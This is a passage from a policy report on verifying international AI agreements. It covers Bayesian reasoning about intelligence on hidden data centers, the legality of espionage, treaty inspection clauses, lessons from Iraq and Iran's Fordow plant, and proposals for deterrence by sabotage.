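Nobody knows the ratios precisely. If each of the three were half as large, the result would be 65% instead of 94%. The starting estimate matters just as much. With a 1% starting probability and the original ratios, the same evidence would give only 38%. If analysts had instead picked one building from 2,000 with similar electrical loads, equally strong clues would give it about a 3% chance of being the hidden site. Analysts should therefore report the range of answers that reasonable assumptions produce, at least within their own government. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumption to check first.

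### When a search finds nothing

The same method works for a search that fails. Suppose that three independent methods would have a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of detecting the hidden site, with no false alarms, and that all three find nothing. The chance of missing a real site would be:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0525, so the probability falls from 20% to about 5%. That is a useful reduction, but a one-in-20 chance of a secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents might still worry a rival government. To bring the probability below 1%, the search would need about a 96% chance of finding the site if it existed.

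The calculation is too optimistic if the methods tend to miss the same sites. Suppose that half of all hidden sites are so well protected that no method can detect them, while the methods detect 100%, 80% and 60% of the other half. The average detection rates are still 50%, 40% and 30%, but the search misses half of all sites, and finding nothing reduces the probability of a hidden site only to 11%.

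A search can be valuable even if it can't rule out cheating, because the possibility of getting caught may deter a government from trying. Parshall uses a simple rule from the theory of inspections, in which a rational government cheats only if:

Chance of getting caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

The three methods together have a 79% chance of detecting the site. By this rule, that would deter a government unless it valued success at almost four times the penalty for failure. A leader who expected a secret AI project to bring lasting military dominance might well value success that highly. Deterrence also depends more on the leader's own estimate of the chance of getting caught than on the true figure, which the searchers may be keeping secret.

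A failed search cannot make a hidden site more probable, however well the site is concealed, as long as the methods are at least as likely to raise an alarm when a site exists as when it doesn't. If the searchers had no chance of finding the site, the failure leaves the probability unchanged. Analysts of Iraq's weapons programs erred in both directions when they interpreted failed searches.

### Two mistakes about Iraq

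Before 1991, governments were too reassured by clean inspections of Iraq's declared nuclear sites, which missed the secret enrichment work that a defector later revealed. If such inspections had a 5% chance of exposing a secret program, a government that thought one was 20% likely should have lowered its estimate only to about 19% after a clean result. Baker notes that Iraq came close to developing a nuclear weapon despite the inspections.

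The shock made analysts determined not to underestimate Iraq again. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons. They expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and said they were probably seeing only part of its programs because Iraq was so good at hiding them. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

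Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from "Curveball", an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq made the weapons in laboratories on trucks. The Germans passed on almost 100 reports of these claims but did not let the Americans question Curveball directly. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that American agencies had based their belief in the mobile laboratories almost entirely on this one source. The agencies had cited other informants as support, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified one of them as a fabricator and had failed to withdraw that person's report. Curveball admitted in 2011 to making up the story.

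Satellite images could have exposed the invention, because they showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trucks used at one site. According to the commission, analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In effect, they changed their theory about Iraqi deception so that they could keep believing their source. A wall there was far more likely if Curveball was lying than if he was telling the truth, so it should have greatly reduced their confidence in him.

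The chemical weapons judgment shows a different problem. Analysts had seen more and more tanker trucks of a type they associated with moving chemical weapons. But the United States had also been photographing the sites more often, which alone could have explained the increase. The same could easily happen in a search for data centers. If a tip leads a service to photograph one province every day, its analysts will find more suspicious buildings there than in provinces they photograph once a month.

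Some experts did offer an innocent explanation in time. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets. The estimate recorded their dissent, but most of the agencies still treated the tubes as evidence of a nuclear program. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the agencies had not used "red teams" or devil's advocates, whose job is to attack the prevailing view. An outside team would probably have noticed how much depended on Curveball, but the dispute over the tubes suggests that its superiors might have ignored its warning.

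The agencies should also have become much less certain by March 2003. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections before the war, including at places that foreign intelligence services had suggested. They found no active weapons programs. If Iraq's programs had been as extensive as the agencies had estimated, the inspectors would probably have found something.

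Similar reasoning appears in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, which suggests that a large military complex near Beijing could contain a secret AI data center. The article reports no public evidence of one, based on a preliminary review by a non-specialist, and adds that China would of course try to conceal any evidence. Possible concealment is a fair reason not to dismiss the idea, but it doesn't make the idea more likely. A large AI campus would need hundreds of megawatts and a way to get rid of the heat. If specialists looked for the power lines and cooling plant and found neither, they should lower their estimate of the probability that the data center exists, though only slightly if they thought China could have hidden both underground.

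## What international and domestic law permits

Most ways of searching for a hidden data center in another country are crimes there. Lawyers disagree about whether they also break international law. The dispute could affect an AI agreement, because at least one treaty lets a state use its own intelligence to support an inspection request only if it collected that intelligence lawfully.

### Is peacetime espionage legal?

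No general treaty bans or permits espionage in peacetime, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has avoided ruling on it. *The Riddle of the Sands* (Terry, 2020) describes three positions scholars have taken on its legality.

Some scholars consider espionage lawful. They rely on the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that a state is presumed free to act unless it has accepted a limit on its freedom. They add that every state spies, and that governments are less likely to go to war if they know what their rivals are doing. A few argue that spying is so widespread that it has become a right under customary law, which arises when states widely follow a practice and treat it as legally justified.

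Terry replies that no state accused of espionage has ever claimed that it was legal. Accused states deny the spying or stay silent. *Why Silence Isn’t (Always) Golden*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, similarly argues that a state can't establish a legal right through operations it refuses to acknowledge. Terry also points out that arms control treaties explicitly grant rights of inspection, which suggests that entering without permission is unlawful. This argument is weaker, because inspectors work openly and with the host's help, and states might want inspection rights for that reason even if spying were legal.

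Others, including Terry, consider most espionage unlawful. In their view, an intelligence officer working abroad exercises government power on another state's territory, which the *Lotus* judgment also forbids. US Secretary of State Christian Herter told the Senate in 1960 that all espionage violates sovereignty. Nearly every country criminalizes espionage, though a state can punish conduct that international law allows.

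The remaining view is that international law does not regulate espionage, so states may spy and their targets may punish the spies they catch. Germany's Constitutional Court took roughly this position when it decided whether prosecutors could try former East German spies.

The legal scholar Lubin proposes a "liberty right" to spy, under which the target would not have to tolerate the spying. The right would cover only spying for national security or for international stability and cooperation. Checking whether a rival is complying with a treaty seems to serve both purposes.

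International courts have done little to punish spying. When Iran accused US embassy staff of spying, the ICJ held in 1980 that Iran could expel them or break off relations. The dispute over whether spying is legal probably affects what evidence a government can openly use more than whether it spies.

### Agents, electricity data and foreign computers

Recruiting an agent inside the target country is the hardest method to defend, because an officer works there without the host's permission, but whether this breaks international law is unsettled. The Lieber Institute's *International Law and Intelligence Gathering* (2024) notes that the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* could not agree on whether a state violates another's sovereignty simply by having people there without consent. The manual is a nonbinding 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, written by experts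 invited by a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. The host country can generally only expel an officer who has diplomatic status, but it can prosecute the local agent.

International law has no special rule for electricity data, so legality depends on how an intelligence service gets the data. The service can freely use published statistics, or records of orders that a turbine maker in its own country hands over. Paying a utility engineer for meter readings amounts to recruiting an agent, and copying them from the utility's server is a cyber operation. A frequency sensor in a rented apartment is harder to classify, because it measures something anyone with an outlet could measure, but a foreign government would be secretly collecting the data on the host country's territory. The host country's law may be stricter than international law. In 2023 China widened its Counter-Espionage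 Law to cover data related to national security, which could easily include a province's load records.

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Peacetime cyber espionage* quotes the Tallinn Manual's rule that cyber espionage by states "does not per se violate international law", although the method used might. Most of the manual's experts thought that copying data from a foreign server violates sovereignty only if it causes harmful effects there. On that view, an intelligence service could lawfully copy a foreign utility's billing records but not cause a blackout in the process.

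Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues that an intrusion can violate sovereignty without causing harm. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, US officials called it a clear violation of sovereignty without alleging any damage. Terry sees no reason to treat an intrusion into a server differently. The table combines Terry's account of governments' positions with one from Just Security, a law and policy website.

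| Position on copying data from a foreign server | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Unlawful even if it does no harm | African Union (55 states), Austria, France, Iran |
| No state should engage in cyber espionage | China |
| Not unlawful in itself | Canada, New Zealand, United States |
| Could violate sovereignty in some circumstances | Costa Rica |
| Sovereignty is a principle, not a rule a state can break | United Kingdom |

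An American operation against a Chinese utility could therefore be lawful in the US view and unlawful in China's. China has carried out large-scale cyber espionage despite its stated position, so such statements are a poor guide to what governments will do. They are more useful for predicting what each government would say if the other presented stolen files as evidence.

The United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets online to help their own companies. An intelligence service could copy a chipmaker's delivery records to check compliance with a treaty without breaking that agreement, but giving the company's chip designs to a competitor would break it.

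### Treaty clauses on national technical means

Some arms control treaties avoid part of this dispute by expressly permitting certain kinds of collection. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use "national technical means of verification" to provide "assurance of compliance", but only "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. The United States and Russia used very similar wording in New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026.

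Neither treaty defined national technical means. Governments generally took the term to include satellites, as well as radars and listening posts outside the other country's territory. Flying a spy plane over that territory without permission would fail the test of consistency with international law.

The ban on concealment also has limits. The ABM Treaty did not require changes to existing construction practices, and New START exempted shelters that protected weapons from the weather. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained that the shelters American crews used over Minuteman missile silos were hiding the work, and the United States eventually made them about half as large. For data centers, a similar clause might forbid a false roof like the one on Syria's reactor, but it would hardly forbid ordinary roofs, which hide the chips just as well. A government could also say that it enclosed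 its cooling equipment to reduce noise.

Recruited agents almost certainly fall outside these clauses, because they are not "technical". Cyber operations are technical, but governments disagree about whether they are consistent with international law. The ban on interference is a stronger reason to exclude cyber operations. If hacking counted as a national technical means, a utility that removed foreign software from its computers would be breaking the treaty, and governments would be very unlikely to agree to that.

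Treaties can still protect access to a specific kind of information. In SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty that never entered into force, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to encrypt missile-test signals if this would impede verification. START I later required them to share almost all such data. An AI agreement could similarly require parties to share certain grid measurements, without giving anyone the right to enter a utility's network.

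### What can justify an inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which has not entered into force, has the most specific rule on evidence for inspection requests. A state must base its request on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, "technical information" from national technical means used in line with international law, or both. An agent's report alone would not qualify. The state could presumably use a satellite image taken because of an agent's tip, since the rule doesn't restrict a state's reasons for pointing a satellite at a site.

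When China signed the CTBT, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification rights, "including the use of espionage or human intelligence", to infringe its sovereignty. It would probably raise the same objection in talks on AI.

The IAEA has more freedom in what evidence it can use. North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples that indicated several operations, so North Korea had probably made more. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had produced.

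On 9 February 1993, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. The agency's standard agreement with North Korea allowed it to do so if it judged the information it already had to be inadequate, even without proof of a violation. North Korea called the sites military and objected to the agency's use of intelligence from a hostile country. The IAEA showed the American images to its governing board, which on 25 February called on North Korea to grant access within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the special inspection never took place.

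The agency's own samples made the American images much more persuasive because they gave the board a reason for suspicion that didn't come from North Korea's enemy. An inspectorate looking for AI chips might find a similar reason in a declared site's records, for example if servers had been removed without explanation.

Treaties also differ in who can stop an inspection:

| Agreement | Basis for the request | Decision |
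|---|---|---|
| CTBT | Monitoring data or lawfully obtained technical information | Needs 30 votes on a council of 51 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | "All appropriate information" behind the concern | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it |
| IAEA special inspection | Inadequate information, which may include states' intelligence | Needs the state's consent, or a board decision that access is urgent |
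| Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | Needs consensus on a council led by the United States and China |

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections hardest to block. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

### Intelligence in the draft AI agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement borrows its language on national technical means from the ABM Treaty. Parties would use these means consistently with international law, and would promise not to interfere with each other's technical means or use concealment to impede them. The draft also lets parties use "intelligence community resources" for monitoring, a much broader phrase that could include spies and hacking. But the ban on interference covers only technical means, so a party could still arrest spies and remove intruders from its networks.

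The draft does not require anyone to spy, because its drafters expect governments to do so for their own security. A technical body would collect what states chose to share and pass it unfiltered to the United States and China. That would reassure both governments, but a smaller country might hesitate to submit a report that could expose its source to them.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. At that rate, checking about 100 suspicious sites, the number in the earlier power-use example, would take five years. The consensus rule is a more serious problem, because the United States and China would be the council's first members and each could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after its own government had agreed to the inspection.

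The whistleblower clause may do more for human sources than the intelligence clauses do. It protects people, including officials, contractors and suppliers, who "in good faith" give credible information to the coalition or to any party. An engineer who told the CIA about a hidden Chinese data center could qualify, and China would have promised not to imprison that engineer. The United States would have made the same promise about an American who went to Chinese intelligence. Both countries would have to rewrite their espionage laws, so this is one of the draft's provisions least likely to be adopted.

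### Surveillance law in the United States and Germany

American law gives foreigners abroad much less protection from surveillance than people in the United States. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies require US communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of non-Americans whom they believe to be abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. In 2024 Congress extended the law to more companies with access to communications equipment. The New York Times reported that the change followed a dispute over a data center. Agencies could target a Chinese official who used an American email service or a foreign company that rented American servers.

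Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it has continued. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a court approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets agencies keep collecting until that certification expires, which should be in March 2027. Companies must still comply, though McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that some lawmakers feared companies would go to court and stop supplying data in the meantime. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill. The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications.

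US agencies could keep searching for a data center in China even if Section 702 ended permanently, because they do much of their collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, without approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Losing Section 702 would hinder the search more if the evidence were on an American company's servers.

In the United States, investigators can often get electricity records without a search warrant. In 2012 a federal appeals court enforced a Drug Enforcement Administration subpoena for records from an Alaskan utility. Detailed readings have more protection. In 2018 another appeals court held that the city of Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search under the Constitution when it recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the search because the city was running a utility and not looking for crimes, but suggested it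 might decide differently if police had easy access to the data. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that police need a warrant to aim a thermal camera at a home. That ruling could protect a small cluster in someone's basement, but a warehouse owner has a weaker claim to privacy.

The random business inspections that Parshall proposes could be lawful even if the owners refused. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant when an owner refuses, but that they can get one without evidence against that particular business if they show that they chose it under a neutral plan. Congress would still have to create the inspection program.

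Germany gives foreigners more protection. In 2020 its Constitutional Court ruled that the constitutional right to private communications also protects foreigners abroad from the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The BND may still monitor them in bulk, but the law must limit the purposes and provide independent oversight. The ruling also restricts what the BND can share with foreign partners, which could slow a joint search.

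German law also lists who may use smart-meter data and for what purposes. But a state can get some information by making companies report it. A 2023 law required operators of data centers with a connected load of at least 300 kW, enough for about 230 H100s, to report their energy use. An operator hiding a site would not comply, but the reports would help investigators rule out lawful sites.

### Employees who reveal state secrets

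An employee who exposes a secret government data center may be revealing classified information. In the United States, intelligence employees and contractors can report serious wrongdoing to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to Congress's intelligence committees. The law doesn't protect them if they tell a newspaper or a foreign inspector. The Espionage Act has no public-interest defense, and in some cases the maximum penalty for giving defense secrets to a foreign government is death.

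Countries have been more generous to other countries' informants than to their own. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 US law that lets the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year, along with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to Soviet weapons scientists. They note that the IAEA's safeguards rules do not protect informants whose government retaliates. They propose basing asylum on the 1951 Refugee Convention, but think it may need amending to cover people who report on AI.

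In 1931 a German court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky of betraying military secrets after his magazine reported that Germany was secretly developing military aviation in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Under today's German criminal code, a breach of agreed arms limits is not a state secret if Germany is hiding it from its treaty partners. But someone who gives such information to a foreign power, and thereby seriously endangers Germany's security, can still receive the same punishment as a traitor. An engineer who knew of a hidden German data center might therefore be safer telling a newspaper than telling another party to the agreement, though the exception would apply only if a court accepted that limits on AI were arms limits.

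## Using secret intelligence inside a verification agreement

A government that is confident it has found a hidden data center still has to get the site closed or inspected. Unless it is willing to attack the site, it has to persuade somebody else, such as the owner's government, an inspectorate or its own allies. The best way to persuade them is to show the evidence, but that may reveal its source.

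### Choosing a response

The table lists the main responses, roughly from the quietest to the most severe.

| Response | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private protest | A channel to the other government | The owner moves the chips and hunts for the source |
| Sharing with an inspectorate | Officials whom the intelligence service trusts | A leak, or a report too vague to use |
| Challenge inspection | An exact location and a right of access | Inspectors arrive too late, or the site is innocent |
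| Publication | Evidence that outsiders can check | The service loses its source |
| Sanctions | Support from the target's main trading partners | Retaliation, and a long wait for results |
| Withdrawal | Allies who accept the accusation | The cheating state is free of all limits |

A private protest lets an honest government explain itself. The Soviet Union took its complaint about American missile-silo shelters to a closed US–Soviet commission, so the United States could shrink the shelters without a public quarrel. But if the other government is cheating, a private protest mainly warns it that it is under suspicion.

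How sure a government needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a response does an amount of good B if the site exists and an amount of harm C if it doesn't. The response is worthwhile if the probability of a hidden site is above:

C ÷ (B + C)

If a mistaken private question does a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good, the government needs only a 9% probability that its suspicion is correct. If mistaken sanctions do four times as much harm as correct ones do good, it needs 80%. Losing a source reduces the benefit of even a correct accusation, which raises the threshold.

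Even strong evidence can take years to produce a result. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

A country that leaves a treaty because it believes another party is cheating can end up worse off. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, but its inspections ended in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, it relied on its own intelligence and did not publicly name the missile for about three years. Russia replied that the charge was too vague to answer. The United States left the treaty in 2019, after which neither country had to limit these missiles.

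### The disclosure problem

Governments that know about a violation often keep quiet. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue that revealing intelligence can bring "incrimination benefits", such as support for sanctions. Revealing it also has "adaptation costs", because people who learn how a spy service watches them will change what they do. When both are large, the government faces what Carnegie and Carson call a disclosure dilemma.

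During the wars in Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders then had the bodies dug up and scattered. The United States won much support in 1962 by publishing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, but Carnegie and Carson quote a March 1963 CIA memo warning that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

The government could leave out the sensitive details, but the accusation would be less convincing because governments have reasons to lie about their rivals. This happened for several years in the INF dispute.

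The risk of revealing evidence of a hidden data center would depend on how the evidence was collected. A satellite photograph of cooling towers reveals little about intelligence methods because everyone knows about satellites, although the owner may hide future towers under a roof. A copy of a supplier's order book could lead investigators to the hacked server it came from. An account of a meeting that six people attended could get one of them killed. But the photograph is also the weakest evidence that the building is for AI, so the safest evidence to show may not be enough.

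Carnegie and Carson propose that the government show its evidence only to an international organization that can keep secrets. The organization would check the evidence and publish its conclusions without the sensitive details. The war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia adopted such procedures, and the United States then gave it intelligence that helped indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Almost half of the international organizations in Carnegie and Carson's data have some process for handling confidential information.

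The IAEA is the most relevant example. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) finds that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, countries shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is easy to believe, but the fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy alone, because the IAEA also gained wider inspection rights after the 1991 Gulf War. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) also describes intelligence sharing as critical to verification, despite the risks to intelligence agencies and the inspectorate.

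An inspectorate may still be unable to tell whether the intelligence is genuine. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) notes that countries degrade photographs before handing them over, which makes them harder to authenticate. In 2009 the IAEA had documents from Western agencies suggesting that Iran had worked on a nuclear warhead. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the board that such work was highly probable if the documents were authentic, but added, "I should underline 'if' three times".

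Leaks can discredit the inspectorate as well as expose the source. In 2012, officials from an unnamed country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a document with calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield. According to Hibbs, people in Vienna suspected that the leakers wanted to stop negotiations with Iran. Russia was already calling the IAEA's methods "intelligence-driven", and Iran's ambassador used the leak to argue that Western countries wanted the agency to spy on developing ones. China would have reason to make the same argument about an AI inspectorate that relied on the CIA.

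A government can also decide which violations to report. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was lying about its nuclear weapons program, but kept the information to itself. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicizing a violation can lead other countries to cheat. They may conclude that breaking the rules is common and carries little stigma, or they may feel directly threatened and start programs of their own. Using declassified documents, Carnegie and Carson find that American leaders tended to hide violations that they thought they could not reverse and that might lead others to follow.

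The same could happen with AI. If the United States discovered a hidden Chinese cluster and had no way to stop it, telling India or the Gulf states might lead them to build their own. Other parties to an agreement therefore couldn't take American silence as evidence that everyone was complying.

### How three governments revealed Fordow

On 25 September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant. The site, now called Fordow, is inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The three countries' intelligence services had known about it for several years.

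The White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) gives the American account of why US analysts looked for a secret enrichment plant in Iran. IAEA inspectors were already watching the plant at Natanz, so the analysts reasoned that Iran would need a second, secret one if it wanted a bomb.

The officials said that revealing the site early would have been a "terrible mistake" because the building could have had several uses at that stage. Crail reports in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* that the United States reached high confidence about its purpose only in 2009. That summer, the three countries' intelligence services began preparing a joint briefing for the IAEA.

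Then the Americans learned that Iran knew the site was no longer secret. On 21 September Iran sent the IAEA a short letter saying it was building a new pilot plant. On 23 September President Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, about the site. The three services briefed the IAEA on 24 September and, after the public announcement the next day, shared technical details with Russia, China and Germany.

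The decision to go public was easier because Iran had learned that the site had been found and would probably have tightened its security anyway. The officials still refused to say which country had found the site, when it had done so or how Iran had found out. But they could argue from the plant's capacity without depending on a source. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with about 50,000 planned at Natanz. They said 3,000 was too few for commercial fuel but enough for a bomb or two a year. A similar argument for a data center might compare the building's power supply with the needs of the business that supposedly occupies it.

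Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* lists a calculation by the Federation of American Scientists that the plant was too small to be useful for either reactor fuel or weapons, which weakens this argument from size. Iran said it wanted the plant as a backup in case of attack. It also argued that it had to declare a plant only six months before bringing in uranium. The IAEA held that Iran had accepted a stricter rule in 2003 and couldn't drop it unilaterally.

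The New York Times, as quoted in The National's *US sees nuclear revelations from Iran as source of leverage*, reported that going public about Iran's undeclared plant was partly meant to win over hesitant governments. This seems to have worked. On the day Obama told him about it, Medvedev said that sanctions were sometimes inevitable, and in June 2010 Russia and China voted for new ones. Iran let inspectors in, and their report raised concern that there might be more undeclared sites. But Iran kept the plant and was enriching uranium there by early 2012.

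The disclosure didn't convince everyone. *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (Porter, 2009) pointed out that the news coverage relied entirely on anonymous officials at one briefing, and that Iran had written to the IAEA first. The United States itself said the discovery did not contradict its 2007 judgment that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program in 2003.

Fordow was also a fairly easy case. A permanent inspectorate was ready to visit, nobody could move the plant, and it was not yet running, so the governments had time to wait.

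### When inspections reveal targets

The United States bombed Iran's Fordow plant in June 2025, nearly 16 years after Iran admitted that it existed, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. American planners had their own intelligence on the plant, so IAEA inspections may have added little to what they knew, but any government deciding whether to open its secret sites is likely to remember the bombing.

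*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries seldom limit their weapons mainly because they fear what monitoring would reveal. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

Their model gives a minimum chance of detection for an agreement to hold. Ignoring the discount they apply to future gains, the condition is:

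[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying, which the cheater loses if its program succeeds or is detected. G is the value of success compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of trying.

As an invented example, suppose S is 3, G is 6 and k is 0.5. If a secret program has a 20% chance of success in each period, the agreement needs only a 4% chance of detection. If faster technical progress doubles the chance of success to 40% and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to 39%. Rapid AI progress could therefore make an agreement unworkable even if the searchers were as good as before.

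Spying alone can sometimes meet the requirement. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. The British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one before long. Governments could not agree on similar limits for aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Inspections might have helped, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

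Large AI data centers are big and slow to build, like battleships, but they also have ordinary civilian uses, like aircraft factories. A search for very large sites might work without inspections, but a limit on what the chips compute would require them.

The INF negotiations show how a better inspection method can protect secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The treaty both sides eventually signed relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. AI researchers hope to build devices that would similarly check a data center's work without copying its models.

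Countries may be less reluctant to reveal where a data center is than what is inside it. Baker notes that nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. A military that runs its planning software in the same building as a suspected training cluster would have much more to hide from a visitor.

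### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

Iraq's leaders had good reason to think that inspectors would help their enemies. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programs while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

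The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam's regime to open. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programs also protected him. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discussed whether accepting an inspection request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

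In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. That March, The Washington Post reported that American technicians had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera-monitoring system without telling its leaders. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, but the reports made it much harder to defend sending them back. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, which had borrowed many of its inspectors from governments, with a body whose inspectors worked for the UN. The new inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

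Coe and Vaynman conclude that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had posed no threat to the regime. That is hard to prove, since some American officials wanted to remove Saddam anyway. But the spying clearly gave Iraq a reason to refuse access even if it had no banned weapons, so outsiders could no longer tell whether a refusal meant it was hiding them.

UNSCOM needed photographs and tips from intelligence agencies to find what Iraq had hidden. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, would accept intelligence from governments but would not let inspectors collect it for them. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule, although a state that suspected spying would want a way to check that inspectors were following it.

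### Deterrence by sabotage

Instead of relying on inspectors, a government might threaten to sabotage any dangerous AI project it finds. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one country seems close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage its projects, perhaps first by hacking and eventually by bombing data centers. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think major powers are already in it.

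Sabotage needs no treaty, but it does require very good intelligence, because a country can't attack a data center it hasn't found. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has described this as an observability problem, since governments could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one because they misread the signs. Other critics doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state and worry that strikes on data centers would start a war.

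Israel's destruction of the Syrian reactor in 2007 is the best precedent for the proposal. Syria did not retaliate and apparently never rebuilt. But the reactor was a single building that had not started operating, and Syria was much weaker than Israel. A trained AI model fits on a few hard drives, so destroying the data center after training would not destroy the model.

The threat of attack also encourages concealment. In 2009 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization explained the Fordow enrichment plant by saying that threats against Iran required it to spread out its facilities. Whether or not this was the real motive, a government that expects attacks on its data centers has a reason to hide some of them even if it intends to obey an agreement, so hidden sites would be weaker evidence of cheating.

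The threat of sabotage could still help an agreement if governments reserved it for a state that refused an inspection. That would work only if the state believed that admitting inspectors would make the site safer. If the threat remained after the inspection, the state would only have given its rivals better information for sabotaging the site.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it would tolerate, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed on other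 points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

The dispute was hard to settle on technical grounds because the chance of catching a secret test could depend more on intelligence than on whether inspectors made three visits or seven. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of which was a secret test. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would give them a 6% chance of picking the right one, and seven would give them 14%. If intelligence narrowed the list to 10, the chances would be 30% and 70%.

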